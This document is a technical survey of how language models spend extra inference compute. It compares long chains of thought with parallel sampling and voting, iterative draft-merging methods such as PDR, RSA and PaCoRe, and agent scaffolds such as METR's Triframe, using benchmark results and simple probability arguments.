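Suppose a solution takes m steps, each step is correct with probability p, and a single error makes the answer wrong. One attempt then succeeds with probability p^m, which is about 0.5% when p = 0.9 and m = 50. Adding a second independent attempt doubles the number of tokens and raises the chance that at least one is right to about 1%.

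Now suppose the model spends the second half of the doubled budget on checking each step, and the check catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. The chance of an error at each step falls from 10% to 1%, and the whole solution succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. Matching that rate with separate unchecked attempts would take about 180 attempts and a perfect judge to pick out a correct one. A vote would rarely succeed, because almost every attempt is wrong. The longer run's advantage depends entirely on the check, and if the check catches nothing, half the tokens are wasted.

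Other problems mainly need one good idea. The case for separate attempts is strongest when a model tends to get stuck on a wrong approach. Suppose an attempt starts on the right approach one time in five, and the model never abandons a wrong one. Making a wrong attempt longer then achieves nothing, but eight separate attempts have a 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, chance of including at least one right approach, though a vote or a judge still has to find it. If the model could abandon wrong approaches, a long chain could try eight in turn and would have the same chance, plus some knowledge of what had failed.

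Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, built a task that consists only of dependent steps. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn they named one or more words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. This required no planning and no outside knowledge. If a model gets each step right with a constant probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with success rate s is

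H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At a success rate of s = 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can complete about 693. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore let a model finish much longer tasks.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether parallel sampling could replace a chain of thought in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma3. At every turn, they sampled enough direct answers to match the average token count of a chain of thought, then took a majority vote. The vote did only slightly better than a single direct answer and far worse than the chain of thought.

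If the errors had been independent, the vote should have helped a great deal. At 90% accuracy per step, for example, a vote over five samples would raise accuracy to 99.1% and increase the number of steps the model could complete at a 50% success rate from about 7 to about 81. The small gain suggests that the samples tended to repeat the same mistakes, or that the direct answers were wrong too often for a vote to correct them. The test also put the parallel method at a disadvantage, because its samples were answers given without reasoning. It shows that many immediate answers don't replace one reasoned answer, but it doesn't compare several reasoned answers with one longer chain.

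Sinha and colleagues point out that a neural network could in theory learn to add a whole list of numbers at once, which would make the task less sequential than it looks. They therefore also had models multiply 2 × 2 matrices, and even the largest models failed to multiply two matrices without a chain of thought. In the addition task, a chain of thought let models perform many more additions in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four without one, while R1 could perform over 100 and GPT-5, a leading model at the time, managed 2,176.

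The same study found that when the experimenters put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns in a long run, models that answered directly, including larger ones, made more mistakes in later turns. A fresh attempt avoids this because it starts without the earlier errors. But Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were equally accurate whatever the error rate in the record. This may be because the software removed their earlier chains of thought, or because reinforcement learning had made them less likely to continue a pattern. A fresh start may therefore help reasoning models less than models that answer directly.

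### A proof that depth can be worth exponentially many attempts

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) formalized the argument about dependent steps as theorems in *Let Me Think!*. Their task uses a graph, a set of points with links between some of them. The model is given a shuffled list of the links, a starting point and two targets, and has to report which target is connected to the start, so a random guess is right half the time.

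Their first theorem concerns transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. For a graph with n points, a single chain of thought can solve every case if its length is some fixed power of n. If each chain has a constant length instead, a majority vote over any number of chains up to a fixed power of n does hardly better than guessing. The proof uses the complexity theory assumption that TC⁰ does not contain L, which roughly means that circuits of fixed depth can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with a very small working memory. A vote over constant-length chains is equivalent to such a circuit, so adding more votes doesn't overcome the limit.

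Constant-length chains are an extreme case, so Mirtaheri and colleagues also studied chains that are only slightly too short. They assumed that a chain of thought explores a graph by looking up the neighbours of one point at a time. The simplest example has two separate paths of length L. A run that makes L − 1 look-ups always finds the answer, while one that makes at most (L − 2)/2 is right exactly half the time. Combining many of these short runs doesn't help, because none contains information about the answer.

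A harder example, the bridge graph, has d sections in a row, each with a short route of l links and a long route of 2l links that look alike at the junction. For any δ between 0 and 1, a run with (1 + δ)·2ld look-ups succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2). A run with at most (1 − δ)·1.5ld look-ups succeeds with probability at most ½ + exp(−¾dδ²). To do well on the smaller budget, a run must take the short route at clearly more than half of the junctions, and the chance of this falls exponentially with the number of sections. Shortening the chain by somewhat more than a quarter can therefore require a vote over exponentially many chains to compensate.

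The result depends on the look-up assumption, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments but do not prove for real models. They trained small transformers on bridge graphs with different styles of chain of thought. On graphs with five sections, a model trained to write out a full search, including dead ends, solved every case. A model trained to write only the shortest path produced a valid path in 0.0% of cases. It could not identify the short route, so its success rate matched that of choosing randomly at each junction, which is 1 in 768 for this graph. At that rate, an even chance of getting at least one valid path would require about 530 attempts.

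Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters behaved similarly on a two-section graph. Each needed about a thousand tokens of thinking before its accuracy rose above guessing, and below that length extra votes were of little use. Once the chain was long enough, parallel attempts helped, and Mirtaheri and colleagues report that they eventually became the more efficient way to add computation because lengthening an already long chain brought diminishing returns. So even here, a longer chain has the greatest advantage over extra votes when the chain is still shorter than the problem requires. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* similarly argues that, because parallel methods plateau, further progress requires more computation on individual answers.

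### Does dividing the work lose information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a more general argument for a single run. They call a program that passes messages between several model calls a multi-agent system. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that a single run has in its context, and M the messages that the calls pass on. The messages are computed from C, so by a standard result called the data processing inequality,

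I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here the mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. Anyone who has C could write the messages M and then answer as the multi-agent system would, so the best possible answer from C is at least as accurate as the best possible answer from M.

Tran and Kiela say the main condition is that the single run must make perfect use of its context. A real model can overlook a fact in a long text or be distracted by an irrelevant one. A short message with the relevant facts may then be more useful than the full context, even though it contains less information.

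The argument also has a problem when applied to reasoning tasks. A mathematics problem already determines its answer, so a perfect reasoner would need nothing else, and the inequality is true but uninformative. A real model lacks the computation to get from the problem to the answer. The inequality doesn't include a token budget, so it can't be used to predict whether one chain of 10,000 tokens or five of 2,000 is more likely to reach the answer. It applies best to systems in which each call sees only a summary of the earlier work, and less well to an ensemble in which every proposer reads the whole question.

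Tran and Kiela tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue. Their questions require the model to connect several facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Each system had the same limit on thinking tokens. In the ensemble, a judge chose one of several independent answers. The debate had two debaters and a judge. In the sequential team, a planner divided the question into steps for other calls. The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and two benchmarks.

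| Limit on thinking tokens | One run | Ensemble | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 31.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 41.1% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

With a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, the ensemble scored 8.5 points lower than the single run, when each proposer had only a fraction of those tokens. With a limit of 10,000, it scored almost as well, but the systems were no longer using equal numbers of tokens. Under the highest limit, one run of Qwen3-30B on FRAMES used 1,307 thinking tokens on average, while the ensemble used 5,571, and both scored 26.3%. A single run usually stops when it reaches an answer, so raising the limit lets an ensemble use more tokens but hardly changes how many a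 single run uses.

Several multi-agent designs led at 100 tokens, where a single run has too little room to reason usefully. Part of that lead arose because the Gemini models can exceed a requested limit. At that limit, a single run of Gemini 2.5 Flash produced about 177 tokens of visible reasoning, while the sequential team produced about 670. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better in some multi-agent designs at high limits. On MuSiQue with 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and a single run scored 41.9%. Asking the single run to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so most of the gap came from too little thinking in the ordinary run.

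To test the condition about context, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen3-30B's reasoning text before it answered MuSiQue questions, with 1,000 thinking tokens. The single run stayed ahead when they masked 30% of the words or replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential team did better at 70%. Deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce a similar reversal. Dividing the work seems to help most when the text is misleading, but few ordinary reasoning traces are this badly damaged.

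An analysis of individual answers shows how a team can lose a right answer when passing messages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, only the single run was right on 124 MuSiQue questions, and only the sequential team on 72. On the 124 questions, the team's reasoning covered nearly twice as many people, places and other entities as the single run's, but contained the right answer less than half as often. In 23 of those cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. On the 72 questions that only the team got right, its wider search had usually helped, and the single run had considered too few possibilities.

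### Conditions a user can test

The first thing to measure is how often a single attempt finishes before the token limit. If many chains hit the limit, extra tokens should go toward lengthening them, because unfinished solutions contribute little to a vote. If nearly all of them finish, forcing them to continue is likely to be wasteful or harmful, and the remaining options are new attempts or a real revision step.

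A user can settle that choice on a few hundred questions with known answers. If p is the accuracy of one attempt and V the accuracy of a vote over as many attempts as the budget allows, revision with the same budget is better when

(1 − p)·r − p·d > V − p

In Zhao and colleagues' test on AIME 2025, one attempt was right 35.7% of the time and a vote over eight attempts was right 45.9% of the time. Revising a single attempt could use as many tokens as the other seven attempts. If revision made 5% of right answers wrong, it would have to correct about 19% of wrong answers to beat the vote. The correction rate is likely to be higher when each revision uses new information, such as a failed test or an error message from a program. It could well be low if the model only rereads its own work.

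Varying the number of steps in the task also helps. If doubling the number of steps roughly squares the success rate of one attempt (say, from 50% to 25%), errors are accumulating along the chain, and checks during the run should help more than extra attempts. If success depends little on the number of steps but coverage climbs quickly with more samples, the model probably needs a better starting idea, which separate attempts are good at finding. Separate attempts help only if the wrong answers are scattered enough for the right one to win a vote, or if a test can identify it.

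## Does it help to combine parallel drafts over several rounds?

A program can also ask a model for several drafts at once, give it those drafts, and ask for new ones that build on them, repeating this for several rounds. The layers of an MoA work this way, but the original system had only three. Starting in September 2025, several groups ran longer versions with repeated calls to one model, and all reported large gains over a single chain of thought. These methods use many times more tokens than a single chain, so they need to be compared with voting or plain revision that uses the same number of tokens.

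### Parallel-Distill-Refine

Madaan and colleagues introduced Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR) in October 2025. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel and compresses them into a short text, called the workspace, from which it writes the next drafts. Let x be the question, M_r the number of drafts in round r, and C_r the workspace after that round, with C₀ empty. Then

sᵢ = model(x, C_r₋₁) for i = 1, …, M_r

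C_r = distill(x, s₁, …, s_M_r), with C_r at most κ tokens long

The last round has only one draft, which is the answer. Each workspace replaces the one before it, so the model doesn't read more text in later calls than in earlier ones. The program removes the chains of thought and keeps only the written solutions. With one draft per round and no workspace, the method becomes sequential refinement, in which the model keeps rewriting a single solution.

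The workspace can be a summary of what the drafts agree on, where they conflict and what remains open, or it can be a few of the drafts themselves. On AIME 2025, o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 83% to 85% with a summary and 71% to 72% with two drafts picked at random.

In their main comparison, Madaan and colleagues gave every method the same sequential budget. These are o3-mini's scores at 49,000 tokens:

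| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long chain of thought | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| Sequential refinement | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| PDR | 86.7% | 82.9% |

Only the sequential budgets match in this table. PDR's total budget was larger because it also included drafts that were not on the path to the final answer. The 9.8-point gain on AIME 2024 therefore comes with the added cost of those drafts, but with about the same wait.

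PDR's accuracy advantage nearly vanished when both methods used the same total number of tokens. Madaan and colleagues ran sequential refinement for 17 rounds, using 442,000 tokens, and it scored 90.4% on AIME 2024. PDR scored 90.6% with the same total. These scores are evidently for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the other model in the study. Only 172,000 of PDR's tokens had to be generated in sequence, so it saved waiting time but not tokens. Across all the settings tested, sequential refinement gave the best accuracy for a given total with Gemini, while PDR did so with o3-mini. The study did not include a majority vote over the same number of drafts, which would have shown how much the later rounds contributed.

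Training a model to work from a workspace added a few points to its scores. An 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 67.5% on AIME 2024 with one long chain and 75.8% with PDR, at equal sequential budgets. After further training that included PDR rounds, it scored 70.0% with one long chain and 80.8% with PDR.

### Recursive Self-Aggregation

PDR usually narrows the number of drafts from round to round. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method, RSA, that keeps the number constant. The model first writes a population of N drafts. The program then draws N random subsets of K drafts each, and the model merges each subset into a new draft, producing the next population. After T steps, the program returns one draft at random. Every model in an MoA layer reads all of the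 previous answers, but each merging call in RSA reads only K drafts, so the population can be much larger than one prompt could hold.

One example in the paper asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four drafts in the subset ruled out multiples of 5, but only one also ruled out even numbers. The merged solution used both facts, which left ten divisors of the form 3^b · 7^c to check. Three of them end in 1 (1, 21 and 81), so the answer is 103.

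Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-following model, with N = 16, K = 4 and T = 10. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge.

| Method | Calls | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-refinement | 10 | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
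| Four drafts, merged once | 5 | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| Majority vote | 160 | 68.3% | 35.0% | – | 48.2% |
| RSA | 160 | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Only the vote used as many calls as RSA, so it is the fairest baseline here. RSA beat it by 5 points on AIME and by more than 12 on HMMT, where correct answers were rarer and so less likely to win a vote. On SuperGPQA the vote did slightly better. The comparison still favours RSA a little, because nine-tenths of its calls also included four earlier drafts as input, so it processed more text. RSA also improved a much stronger model, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 37.8% to 59.3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

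A short calculation shows why the subset size matters. Suppose that only one of the N drafts is correct, and that a call which reads it among K drafts gives the right answer with probability q. Each new subset contains the correct draft with probability K/N. If subsets of wrong drafts never produce a right answer, the expected number of correct drafts in the next population is

N · (K/N) · q = K·q

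The correct answer tends to become more common each round if q, the chance that the aggregator is right when one of its K drafts is correct, is above 1/K, or 25% when K = 4. In Farmanfarmaian's test, a small aggregator was right about 67% of the time when one of four drafts was correct. At that rate, one correct draft becomes 2.7 on average in the next round. With N = 16 drafts per round, the chance of losing the correct answer in that round is (1 − 0.67/4)¹⁶, or about 5%. If q were 20%, the chance would be 44% in the first round alone.

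N cancels out of the formula, so a correct draft multiplies at the same rate regardless of population size and needs more rounds to spread through a larger population. Venkatraman and colleagues also found that larger populations improved more slowly, but they had higher coverage and could eventually reach higher accuracy. Increasing K sped up the improvement. The largest gain came from reading two drafts instead of one, with little further gain beyond three.

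Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model perform worse with RSA. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a model only to solve problems directly, and with RSA it scored lower than the original model on four of five benchmarks. When half of the training prompts also contained four drafts to merge, the trained model beat the original on four of the five. It improved considerably on LiveCodeBench, although the training data contained no programming problems.

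### PaCoRe

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts more emphasis on training. The researchers, mostly at the Chinese company StepFun, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to merge large sets of drafts. Each draft is a full chain of thought followed by a conclusion, and the program passes only the conclusions to the next round. In the largest setting, the model writes 32 drafts, then 4 new ones that each draw on all 32 conclusions, and then a final answer.

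During training, the model received 16 to 24 conclusions and earned a reward only for a correct final answer. The choice of examples was important, as it was for the trained aggregators that merge drafts once. Hu and colleagues removed mathematics problems on which more than about three-eighths of the drafts were correct, so that copying the most common answer would often fail. Before this training, the model tended to ignore the drafts on programming problems and start again, a habit they call "reasoning solipsism", and extra drafts hardly helped it.

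These are the results on HMMT 2025:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one chain | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Starting model, vote over 16 | 773,000 | 85.9% |
| Starting model, vote over 256 | 12.4 million | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe, 4 drafts | 243,000 | 88.1% |
| PaCoRe, 16 drafts | 869,000 | 92.9% |
| PaCoRe, 32 drafts, then 4 | 1.8 million | 94.5% |
| GPT-5, one chain | 16,000 | 93.2% |

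Voting stopped improving at about 16 samples, while PaCoRe with four drafts beat a 256-sample vote and used about one-fiftieth of the tokens. Part of that lead must come from PaCoRe's extra training, which the voting model did not have. Going from one round of 16 drafts to a round of 32 followed by a round of 4 added 1.6 points but also doubled the tokens, so the table gives little evidence about the value of a second round. The small model eventually overtook GPT-5, but only by generating over 100 times as many tokens.

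Hu and colleagues report that, as training went on, the model more often produced a correct answer from drafts that were all wrong. They take this as evidence that it had learned to combine partial solutions, but a model that was only getting better at mathematics would show the same trend. Telling these explanations apart would require a fresh attempt without the drafts, as in Farmanfarmaian's test. On Apex, a set of extremely hard problems, the starting model solved none and PaCoRe solved 2.3%, so merging drafts over several rounds did not make up for a model that almost never finds a solution.

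StepFun used the method again in a model that also reads images, which *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes.

### Many rounds in separate threads

Several rounds can also help when the drafts are never combined. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, the April 2026 ByteDance study of competitive programming, revising one program beat ranking independent programs at every token budget (about 49% against 45% at 160,000 tokens), but levelled off at about 55%. The study then combined the two methods by running up to 16 independent threads, each with up to 16 rounds of revision. A thread stops early if all the verdicts on its program are positive. When all the threads have finished, the system returns the program with the largest number of positive verdicts.

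Combining the two methods was more accurate than using either alone and raised accuracy to about 61%, compared with about 46% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. But the last 6 points took about 15 times as many tokens as a single thread used, an average of 7.6 million per problem.

Most of those tokens went to picking out the correct program. The final accuracy equals the coverage of 16 single attempts by a model from an earlier stage of the same project, which would take about a million tokens. A user with a perfect set of tests to pick the correct program could have reached the same accuracy with about one-seventh of the tokens.

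In PaCoRe, Hu and colleagues compared many parallel drafts in one round with a series of single drafts, using the same number of chains, and the parallel version was clearly better on HMMT. This seems to contradict the advantage of sequential rounds, but each call in their series saw only the previous conclusion, with no criticism of it, whereas the model in the programming study had a specific objection to respond to.

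### What the rounds contribute

When the model combines drafts, it can use one to correct a mistake in another. A single round already allows this, but later rounds give the model more chances to do it and let good ideas spread to drafts that lacked them.

Working in rounds also allows far more reasoning than one prompt can hold. Thirty-two of PaCoRe's chains come to about 1.5 million tokens, more than ten times the longest output that Hu and colleagues allowed, but the conclusions alone fit easily. When Hu and colleagues passed on the full chains instead, accuracy fell as the number of drafts grew. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* describes a version of RSA that keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of each draft, about a tenth of its reasoning budget, and still performs well. Most of a long chain is apparently unnecessary for the next round.

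Discarding text has risks, though. Madaan and colleagues took four AIME 2024 problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually got wrong and compared PDR with a version that had more drafts and one more round. On two of the problems, 3 of the 32 first drafts were correct. The larger version raised the number of correct runs from 7 to 10 out of 16 on one of these and left it at 3 out of 16 on the other. On the remaining two problems, no first draft was correct and the larger version did not help. They suggest that on one of them the summary gave too much weight to a wrong idea, which later rounds reinforced. When they deliberately filled the workspace with wrong drafts, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell more for o3-mini than for Gemini.

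### How drafts converge

The drafts become more alike with each round. This is partly the aim, since correct drafts all give the same answer, but the drafts can also converge on a wrong one. If coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct draft) stays level while accuracy rises, correct answers are spreading among the drafts. If coverage falls, the model has lost correct answers it had already found.

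Venkatraman and colleagues found that over ten steps, coverage stayed fairly stable on the mathematics benchmarks but fell by 6% to 8% on LiveCodeBench. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that coverage on LiveCodeBench fell steadily under RSA, with two different models. Programming may be more vulnerable because one small error can make a whole program fail, so a model can easily break a correct program when merging it with three faulty ones. *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) reports that coverage and the variety of the drafts also fell on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond after the first few rounds.

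Some convergence would occur even if the models never exchanged drafts. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) measured how much opinions varied within groups of models over ten rounds. When each model worked alone, the variance fell by 44% on average, with nearly all of the drop occurring by the second round. When the models communicated, the variance kept falling and ended 70% to 86% lower, depending on how the experimenters connected them. The models gave opinions on questions with no correct answer, so the study cannot show whether they lost anything useful, but it separates the effect of communicating from the effect of answering repeatedly.

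Later rounds rarely add correct answers that the first drafts lacked, so the first round largely limits the final accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues raised the temperature for the first drafts only. This hardly changed the accuracy of a single draft, but it increased both coverage and accuracy after merging. Maheswaran and colleagues tested the same point by switching which of two models, one strong and one weak, wrote the drafts and which merged them. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-120B drafts merged by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 89%, and the reverse arrangement scored 85%. With a pair of small Qwen3 models on AIME 2025, the score was 88% when the stronger model wrote the drafts and 65% when the weaker one did.

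### Keeping the correct minority

The simplest way to avoid lowering coverage is to select a draft instead of rewriting it, because selection leaves the drafts unchanged. Singh and colleagues had the model compare 16 programs in pairs, mostly those with similar scores so far, and return the program with the best record. After 48 comparisons, this reached 76% on LiveCodeBench, higher than RSA at any of its ten steps and with fewer than half as many calls. Selection also works inside RSA. When they used comparisons after every second round to keep the best 8 of 16 drafts, accuracy on AIME 2025 reached 93.3% sooner than with RSA alone.

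It also helps to stop merging drafts once they agree. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ordinary RSA with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ten rounds scored 93.3%. Maheswaran and colleagues raised this to 97.5% by merging only the groups whose answers differed and using a vote for the rest. When they assigned some of the merging to a second model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, a single round reached 97.5%. That equalled the drafts' coverage, the share of puzzles that at least one draft solved, so another round of selecting among them could not raise the score.

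They argue that using different models also preserves variety, and coverage on GPQA-Diamond held up better when two models shared the merging. The effect on accuracy was small and inconsistent. On that benchmark, adding a cheaper model raised one system's score from 74.0% to 75.9% and lowered another's from 85.0% to 83.6%. Weaker drafts can also mislead a strong model. In *Test-Time Scaling of Divergent-Convergent Reasoning*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B review 25 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem. Its accuracy was 88.1% when all the solutions were its own and 84.0% when they came from a pool that included three weaker models.

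Wen and colleagues also let the number of rounds vary with the question. Eight reviewers each read the current drafts and write an answer, and their answers become the drafts for the next round. The process stops when all eight agree or the budget runs out. On AIME 2024, this scored 93.3% with an average of 36 calls, compared with 88.1% for a single round that used 50. But the 88.1% is the average accuracy of one reviewer. The majority answer of the 25 reviewers was right on 90.0% of the problems, so the real advantage is about one problem in thirty. The average of 36 calls suggests that most questions needed only one or two rounds of review. Unanimous agreement is a convenient stopping signal, but reviewers who have read the same drafts can agree on the same mistake.

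## What happens when an agent samples several actions at every step?

The ensembles discussed so far combine finished answers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. A program called a scaffold prompts the model, runs its commands and returns the results. The scaffold can run the whole task several times and keep one result, or it can ask for several possible actions at every step and execute only one.

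A selector that compares actions has to choose between commands that have not run yet, whereas one that compares finished attempts can use their results and often test them. But each good choice gives all the later steps a better starting point, and a rejected command does no damage because it never runs.

### How Triframe chooses a command

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do without human help, built a scaffold called Triframe that samples several actions at every step and executes one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes it alongside METR's basic scaffold, Modular. At each step in Modular, the model writes one command, and the scaffold executes it and returns the output. In Triframe, the model first writes a plan, then writes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, to make the ideas more varied.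 It then gives each of the six commands two scores between −2 and 2, and the scaffold executes the command with the highest average. The same model does all of this, so Triframe amounts to repeated sampling in which the model scores its own commands.

One of the paper's tasks makes a good example. In a security puzzle, agents had to open a file without knowing its encoding, the rule that turns its bytes into characters. They guessed one encoding after another, and Kwa and colleagues never saw an agent run `file`, a standard command that would have identified it. Suppose Triframe reaches this point and the model's plan is to open the file as UTF-8, the most common encoding, and try others if that fails. The proposals and scores here are invented:

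| Proposed command | Follows the plan | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the file as UTF-8 | yes | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Open it as Latin-1 | yes | 0, −1 | −0.5 |
| Try ten encodings in a loop | yes | 1, 1 | 1.0 |
| Identify the encoding with `file` | no | 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| Print the first 64 bytes | no | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Convert the file to UTF-8 and overwrite it | no | −1, −2 | −1.5 |

Triframe runs `file`, adds the output to the record of the task, and asks for a new plan. The sixth command, which could have ruined the only copy of the file, never runs. But this depends on the model proposing `file`. If it doesn't, the best available choice is the loop, however good the scoring is.

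This step took one plan, six commands and twelve scores, or 19 outputs, where Modular would have needed one. It may have taken only nine calls, because each rater compares all the proposed actions (METR, 2026), so two rating calls could supply the twelve scores. At nine calls per step, a 30-step task would take 270 calls instead of 30, and each call has to read at least part of the record so far. The waiting time grows less than the number of calls, because the commands can be written in parallel and so can the ratings, which leaves three calls in sequence per step.

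### What METR observed

Of the twelve models Kwa and colleagues list, ten ran on the Modular scaffold. The other two were OpenAI's early reasoning models, which seemed to struggle with tools. METR ran o1 on Triframe and o1-preview on a related scaffold called Duet. On Triframe, o1 had a time horizon of about 39 minutes, meaning that it succeeded half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. In data METR published in June 2025, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29 minutes on Modular. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (18 to 82 minutes for o1 and 13 to 58 for Sonnet), and each model has a result on only one scaffold, so it is unclear how much of o1's lead came from Triframe.

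The evidence is more direct for DeepSeek-V3, an instruction-following model. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* states that Modular could not bring out the model's abilities and that switching from an earlier scaffold to Triframe "significantly improved" its performance. With Triframe, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about 30 minutes. METR gives no score for the earlier scaffold, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

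Triframe might have helped DeepSeek-V3 because the model sometimes repeated a failing action many times. Proposals that don't follow the plan can help such a model break out of the loop, and a rater can give a low score to a command that has just failed. Stronger models need this help less. When Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs, repeated actions accounted for 12 of 31 failures by an older GPT-4 model but only 2 of 32 by o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early or submitting unchecked work, which Triframe evidently did not prevent.

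METR did not compare the scaffolds at equal token use for either o1 or DeepSeek-V3. Triframe generates far more text per step, so a longer chain of thought before a single command might have produced some of the same gain. The scaffolds' prompts also differ, and small differences can affect the results. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software and reran five models on the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher on the tasks with the old software, which METR took as reasonable evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold.

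More recent comparisons don't show a general advantage for choosing among actions. In February 2026, METR wrote that it had made most of its measurements with Triframe or ReAct, a simple loop much like Modular. Preliminary results suggested that GPT-5 did better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct. METR also tested the companies' own coding scaffolds, which mainly run one action after another. When it resampled the results, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5, and Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% with Opus 4.5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

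METR now chooses a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small set of development tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page (last updated in May 2026) lists options including ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. The choice can also depend on the task. METR previously used AIDE with DeepSeek-V3 for a set of machine-learning research problems because AIDE did better than Triframe in early runs.

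### A controlled comparison on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) tested three scaffolds on five newer models: Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question, and registered four predictions before collecting the data.

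One scaffold was ReAct. In another, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a full plan before it could use any tools, and a new call carried out the plan. In the third, planner-actor-rater, a planner divided up the task, an actor carried out the parts, and a rater reviewed progress and asked for revisions. Starace first called this design "triframe-style" but renamed it because it lacks Triframe's vote among candidate commands. The study therefore tests whether planning and review help an agent, and provides little evidence about sampling several actions.

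| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The scaffold changes at least one model's Level 1 score by 10 points or more | Held. Haiku's scores differed by 23 points. |
| Stronger models depend less on the scaffold | Failed. Opus had the largest gap in the study, 28 points at Level 2. |
| Planner-actor-rater beats ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1 | Held for the Claude models at Level 2, but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. |
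| Planner-then-executor helps most on tasks with files | Failed. One of ten comparisons supported it, and that result did not survive a check for faulty runs. |

An error in Anthropic's interface interrupted many of the Claude runs. Excluding those runs, planner-actor-rater beat ReAct at Level 2 by 19 points with Haiku, 22 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus. Counting them as failures reduced the advantage to 11 points with Haiku and 14 with Opus, and Sonnet no longer showed a clear advantage. The advantage was 6 points with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.5, and both could be due to chance. At Level 1, only Sonnet showed a clear benefit, and only when the interrupted runs were excluded.

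Some of the Claude models' advantage may have come from different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while planner-then-executor and planner-actor-rater had a search tool and a text editor. Only the comparison between the latter two isolates the structure of the scaffold, and the simpler planner-then-executor sometimes did better. At Level 2, Gemini scored 86.0% with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater. But Haiku did badly when it had to plan everything in advance, scoring only 22.6% at Level 1.

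The more structured scaffolds did not use more tokens. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls and about 4,800 output tokens per attempt, compared with 8.8 calls and 3,100 tokens for planner-actor-rater. The browser may also explain part of the difference in calls, since moving through web pages takes more calls than reading search results. When a tool call went wrong, planner-actor-rater still reached the right answer in 57% of attempts, compared with 38% for ReAct. Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off, and models that plan in a chain of thought might gain less from a separate planning step.

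### Choosing among whole attempts

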